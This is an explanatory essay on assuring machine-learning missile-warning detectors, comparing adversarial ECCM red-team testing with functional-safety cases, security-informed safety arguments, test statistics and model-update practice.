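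The setting also affects whether a disguise is worth using. A disguise raises a missile's chance of escaping detection from 1 to 60 per cent against A, but only from 10 to 15 per cent against B. It also usually reduces the missile's performance, such as its range or payload. If it halved the missile's chance of reaching its target, an opponent would still use it against A but would do better without it against B. ECCM engineers have long aimed for results like B's, where the opponent does better without the deception.

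B misses nine more ordinary launches in every 100 than the other version does. The operators could avoid these extra misses by running both versions and issuing a warning when either detects a launch. Together they would detect at least 99 per cent of ordinary launches and 85 per cent of disguised ones, but they could produce up to twice as many false alarms.

A strategic detector can warn of a large attack without detecting every missile. If ten disguised missiles each had an independent 60 per cent chance of escaping setting A, all ten would escape only about six times in 1,000. But a disguise that hides one missile will probably hide the next for the same reason, so the chance that all ten escape could be close to 60 per cent. When a single missile attacks an aircraft, the aircraft's detector has to detect that missile.

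Even B's 85 per cent is a worst case only among the disguises that somebody has tried.

### What a run of successes proves

If a detector misses a fraction p of launches, the chance that it detects n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After n trials without a miss, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n. A single miss raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

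The Space Force's figures imply five or six real missile events a month. At that rate, a warning centre would need between four and five years to record the 300 launches required to claim 99 per cent detection. Evidence about false warnings is just as limited. If engineers replayed 55 years of satellite recordings, back to the first operational infrared satellite, and the network raised no false warning, they would have shown only that it raises one less than about once in 18 years.

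Software engineers faced this problem before machine learning became common. Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods would require impractically large amounts of testing for such software. Littlewood likewise concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be justified scientifically.

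The 3/n limit also applies only to inputs like those in the test. If 1 per cent of 300 test launches were disguised, a detector could catch all three and still miss up to 63 per cent of disguised launches in general, at the same confidence level. The test would give no information about a disguise that none of the three used.

A series of failed attacks does not produce a rate either. Suppose a red team, a group that attacks a system as an enemy would, tries 300 disguises and the network detects every one. This does not show that fewer than 1 per cent of disguises would work in a war, because an opponent needs only one that works. The result means more if the report also states how long the team searched and how much it knew about the network.

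### The case for the adversarial tradition

Setting A detects only 40 per cent of disguised launches, and an assessor will discover this only by trying to hide launches from the detector. An assessor who relied on typical recordings would measure detection rates of about 99 per cent for A and 90 per cent for B, and would recommend A. This is the main argument for judging a missile-warning detector by ECCM methods.

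Results from tests against a well-informed opponent also stay valid longer. If a disguise fails even when its designers have a copy of the network, a later leak of the network's design makes little difference. The Talos trials used this standard, as do machine-learning researchers who test defences with adaptive attacks.

Monopulse works because the signal's strength cancels out of an equation, so the Talos engineers could predict that certain kinds of jamming would fail, and testers knew which circuits to stress. Nobody has an equation like that for a learned detector's neural network. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes learned perception modules as fragile and lacking any specification of their errors. It proposes correcting their output using "perception contracts", which bound the errors. Engineers would still have to establish those bounds, and an opponent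 would look for scenes in which they do not hold.

The ECCM practice of attacking a sensor therefore carries over to learned detectors, but its best designs may not. Searching for attacks is also harder. Even if an opponent could change only a distant missile's brightness, ten possible levels at each of 20 moments in each of two wavebands would give 10⁴⁰ combinations. Testers would have to use the network's scores to guide their search, and they could not be sure they had found the worst case.

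Engineers can still keep some physical checks outside the network, such as confirmation from radar or a rule that any reported missile must accelerate as a loaded rocket does. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) recommends adding inputs that are harder to falsify, but warns that such measures work only for a limited time.

ECCM also developed in contests where both sides could practise. An army that fires missiles at aircraft can see whether flares come out and change its method for the next attack. If each new disguise has a one-in-five chance of working, an opponent who can try five has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. Someone trying to deceive a strategic warning system usually cannot see how the other side's computers responded to a trial, and may get only one real attempt, with a 20 per cent chance of success and a risk of retaliation if it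 fails. A red-team test with unlimited tries may therefore be too severe for a satellite, and could lead a government to accept setting B's extra misses for little benefit.

This objection is weaker for a learned detector than for an older one, because a network is a file, and an opponent who steals a copy can practise deceiving it in private as often as they like. Without a copy, the opponent could still practise on a substitute.

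Hardening a detector can also create new misses. Suppose the developers try to reduce false warnings by adding decoy fires to the training data and labeling them harmless. The network becomes better at rejecting anything like them, so an opponent who learns what the decoys looked like can make a real launch resemble one. Agahi describes a similar idea, using AI to check a warning by comparing the suspected launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles. This would help dismiss sunlit cloud but would also cast doubt on a real missile with an unfamiliar signature.

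ECCM evidence also does not provide commanders with a failure rate, and much of it is secret, so critics cannot examine the tests. Outsiders broke so many published machine-learning defences partly because they could read the papers and run the code. If a military laboratory attacks its own detector too gently, few people could notice.

### The case for functional safety

Accidents and mistakes caused every major false warning whose origin is known, so a discipline that concentrates on them deals with what has actually gone wrong. It can also cover learned detectors thoroughly. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), by Markus Borg and colleagues, sets out a complete safety case for a network that recognises pedestrians and triggers a car's emergency brake. The car exists only in a simulator, but the case has 34 linked items, including requirements, data records, test results and the arguments that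 connect them.

Borg and colleagues allowed the network to miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres and to report a false one in at most 0.1 per cent of images. They considered braking for a "ghost" somewhat less severe than missing a pedestrian, but much harder for the driver to counteract. The Pentagon's sample requirements for a missile warner, by contrast, left the false-alarm rate "to be determined".

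The car's limit of false reports in 0.1 per cent of images would not suit a missile warner. At ten images a second, it would allow one false report every 100 seconds. The car can tolerate this because it uses the camera only after its radar has found an object on a collision course, whereas a missile warner searches continuously.

Other civil checks would transfer more easily. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) describes how to assess a network that finds the track ahead of a driverless regional train. To measure how much labelling errors matter, developers train one copy of the network on accurate labels and another on deliberately inaccurate ones, then compare their results on the same images. To check simulated training images, they compare the network's accuracy and internal activity on real and simulated scenes. If the activity differs too much,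 the network may be responding to something that exists only in the simulation. Both checks would be useful for a launch detector, which would probably need simulated launches because real ones are scarce.

Neither safety case covers deliberate deception. The train project's risk analysis rated the likelihood of such an attack "negligibly small". Schnitzer and colleagues require only a written argument to that effect, approved by experts, and note that researchers still disagree about whether hardening a network against such attacks is worthwhile. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* gives security a low priority because ISO 21448, the standard it follows, does not cover it. These may be reasonable decisions for a train and a simulated car, and both are on record for a reviewer to challenge, but nobody could honestly make the same argument for a missile-warning detector.

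A safeguard against accidents can even help an opponent. The pedestrian detector has a "safety cage" that reduces ghost braking by rejecting images unlike its training data. In a missile-warning detector, the same safeguard could reject a new type of missile or a disguised one. A satellite warning centre could send rejected cases to an officer, but an aircraft crew would have no time to review them.

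ECCM tests therefore show better whether an opponent can hide a launch, even though they give no failure rate. Functional safety gives better evidence about whether the system will give its own commanders a false warning in peacetime. ECCM tests should count for more with an aircraft's missile warner, because it faces opponents who can practise. For a strategic detector, the two should be weighted more equally, because a false warning could be catastrophic and accidents are the only proven cause of false warnings.

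Two separate assessments, one of natural conditions and one of deliberate attack, could still miss a failure that requires both. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes an experiment combining an altered stop sign with severe sun glare. The vehicle's perception failed completely, and even small changes in the sun's height had a large effect. A civil assessor might test only for glare and a red team might only alter signs, so both could miss a failure that an opponent could cause by altering a sign and waiting for glare.

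### Safety cases with a stated opponent

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use. It divides a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, examined how the possibility of an attack on the system affects such an argument. They reviewed each claim in an outline case for a device such as a smart sensor or an infusion pump.

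Many of the claims needed new material. The original case described the device's surroundings but assumed that nobody there was hostile, so Bloomfield and colleagues added an explicit account of who might attack and with what resources. The claim that the device would remain safe had covered worn parts and changes in use, but now also had to cover attackers who improve, which might shorten how long a buyer could keep the device in service. The claim that the supplier delivers the device the assessors examined became more important, because someone might tamper with it on the way.

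These changes would suit the launch detector. The main claim would be that the network detects launches and avoids false warnings despite an opponent with stated knowledge and equipment. A supporting claim would be that the network on the satellite is the one the red team attacked, not a compressed version of it.

The idea has had some use in civil industry. BSI published PAS 11281, a code of practice for connected vehicles, in 2018. Stroud reports in *PAS 11281* that a proposed guide to the United Nations rules on vehicle cyber security suggests manufacturers may use the code to consider safety and security together. BSI released a revised edition, *PAS 11281:2026 Connected automotive ecosystems*, in April 2026.

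Britain's railways have a similar code. Robin Bloomfield and three colleagues at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, wrote the *Rail Code of Practice for Security-Informed Safety*, which the UK's National Protective Security Authority publishes. Reviewers included Siemens, Alstom, Network Rail and Transport for London. Their involvement shows that the industry takes the idea seriously, but not how many trains or signals have such a safety case. The code gives recommendations and states that it should not be quoted as a specification.

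The rail code grades attackers in seven levels, from people with average computer skills to states that can tamper with products during manufacture. Engineers might design a system to withstand attacks up to a chosen level and rely on recovery plans for anything worse, such as a state attack. This approach would not work for missile warning, where the opponent is often likely to be a state and recovery may be impossible. The levels also describe computer skill, which matters little to someone building a decoy.

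For a launch detector, it would be more useful to grade opponents by what they know:

| What the opponent has | How a red team could imitate this |
|---|---|
| Published descriptions of the satellite | Design disguises from open literature |
| Data similar to the training data | Train a substitute network and attack that |
| The ability to observe the detector's responses | Submit disguises and learn only whether the detector reports a launch |
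| A copy of the network | Use its weights to search for the worst disguise |

The safety case could then state a separate result for each row, so a commander who learned that a copy of the network had leaked would know which result now applied.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), written for Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, is the closest published work to a defence application. It includes a template for a learned camera sensor. The writer of a safety case has to list "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt a claim, and answer each one. Examples include unrealistic simulations, unrepresentative data and deliberately corrupted training data. Bloomfield and colleagues tested the approach in workshops with people from the defence ministry and outside experts.

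The defeaters listed for the learned sensor in the template's summary do not include an opponent who deceives it by manipulating what it sees. One listed defeater is that the algorithm may be unstable, and a suggested response is to test it with small disturbances such as added noise. But testing with random noise almost never reveals the changes that an attacker would choose. The method allows a user to add a defeater such as "an informed opponent can disguise a launch" and answer it with red-team results, but the user has to think of it.

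Combining safety and security assurance has proved difficult even outside missile warning. Johnson and Kelly (2019), at the University of York, observed that no single method for assuring both together was widely used, mainly because real projects are too complicated for one method to cover. They proposed a framework based on a core set of assurance principles. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) builds on this framework and says that there had been little guidance on structuring a joint argument. The club's working group is still writing guidance on evaluating risks that involve both safety and security. A joint safety case for a missile-warning detector would face the same difficulty, since it would have to combine a hardware failure rate with red-team results that don't provide a rate.

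### Red teams and model updates

Any claim about an opponent depends on how hard the red team tried. Two teams working separately can roughly estimate how many weaknesses they missed. Suppose the first team finds ten ways to hide a launch, and the second finds eight, including four of the first team's ten. The second team therefore found 40 per cent of the first team's list. If it also found 40 per cent of all the weaknesses, there are about 20 in total, of which the teams have found 14 and missed about six.

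Borg and colleagues used this kind of estimate, called capture-recapture, to judge how many faults remained in their documents after separate reviewers inspected them. Ladkin suggests in *The Notion of Security Risk* that methods for estimating undiscovered software bugs might also work for undiscovered vulnerabilities. The estimate will be too low if both teams find the easy weaknesses and neither finds the hard ones. Using teams with different backgrounds, such as flare designers and machine-learning researchers, would reduce this problem.

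The red team should not depend on the developers for its budget or for permission to report. It also needs people outside the programme who can read its secret reports and question its methods. The Pentagon's operational test office would be an obvious choice, but it has lost many of its staff since 2025.

Engineers have to reassess the network after every update. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* recommends studying ways to update vulnerable models quickly while preserving what already works. Engineers can start by replaying old recordings, including every past false alarm and every disguise that once succeeded. But passing these tests can be misleading, because the red team fitted those disguises to the old network. The new version may reject them and still be vulnerable to slightly different ones, so the team has to search again using the new network.

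Reusing the same recordings also weakens the statistics. A version that misses 1 per cent of launches has about a 5 per cent chance of detecting 300 in a row. If developers try 20 such versions with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 63 per cent. If they release that version, the 3/n limit no longer applies. The assessor therefore needs some recordings that the developers have never used, and has to replace them as the developers become familiar with them.

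Safety engineers prefer few changes, since each one can introduce a fault, but an opponent's progress may make frequent changes necessary. The rail code recommends updating risk estimates more often when they include attackers, for instance after someone releases a tool that lets unskilled people carry out an expert's attack. If a detector receives an update every month but its red team needs three months to test each version, the version in service will never have been fully tested against attack. A programme could reserve monthly updates for urgent threats and release the rest only after a full red-team search. It should also keep the previous version ready, in case an urgent update makes the detector worse at recognising ordinary launches.
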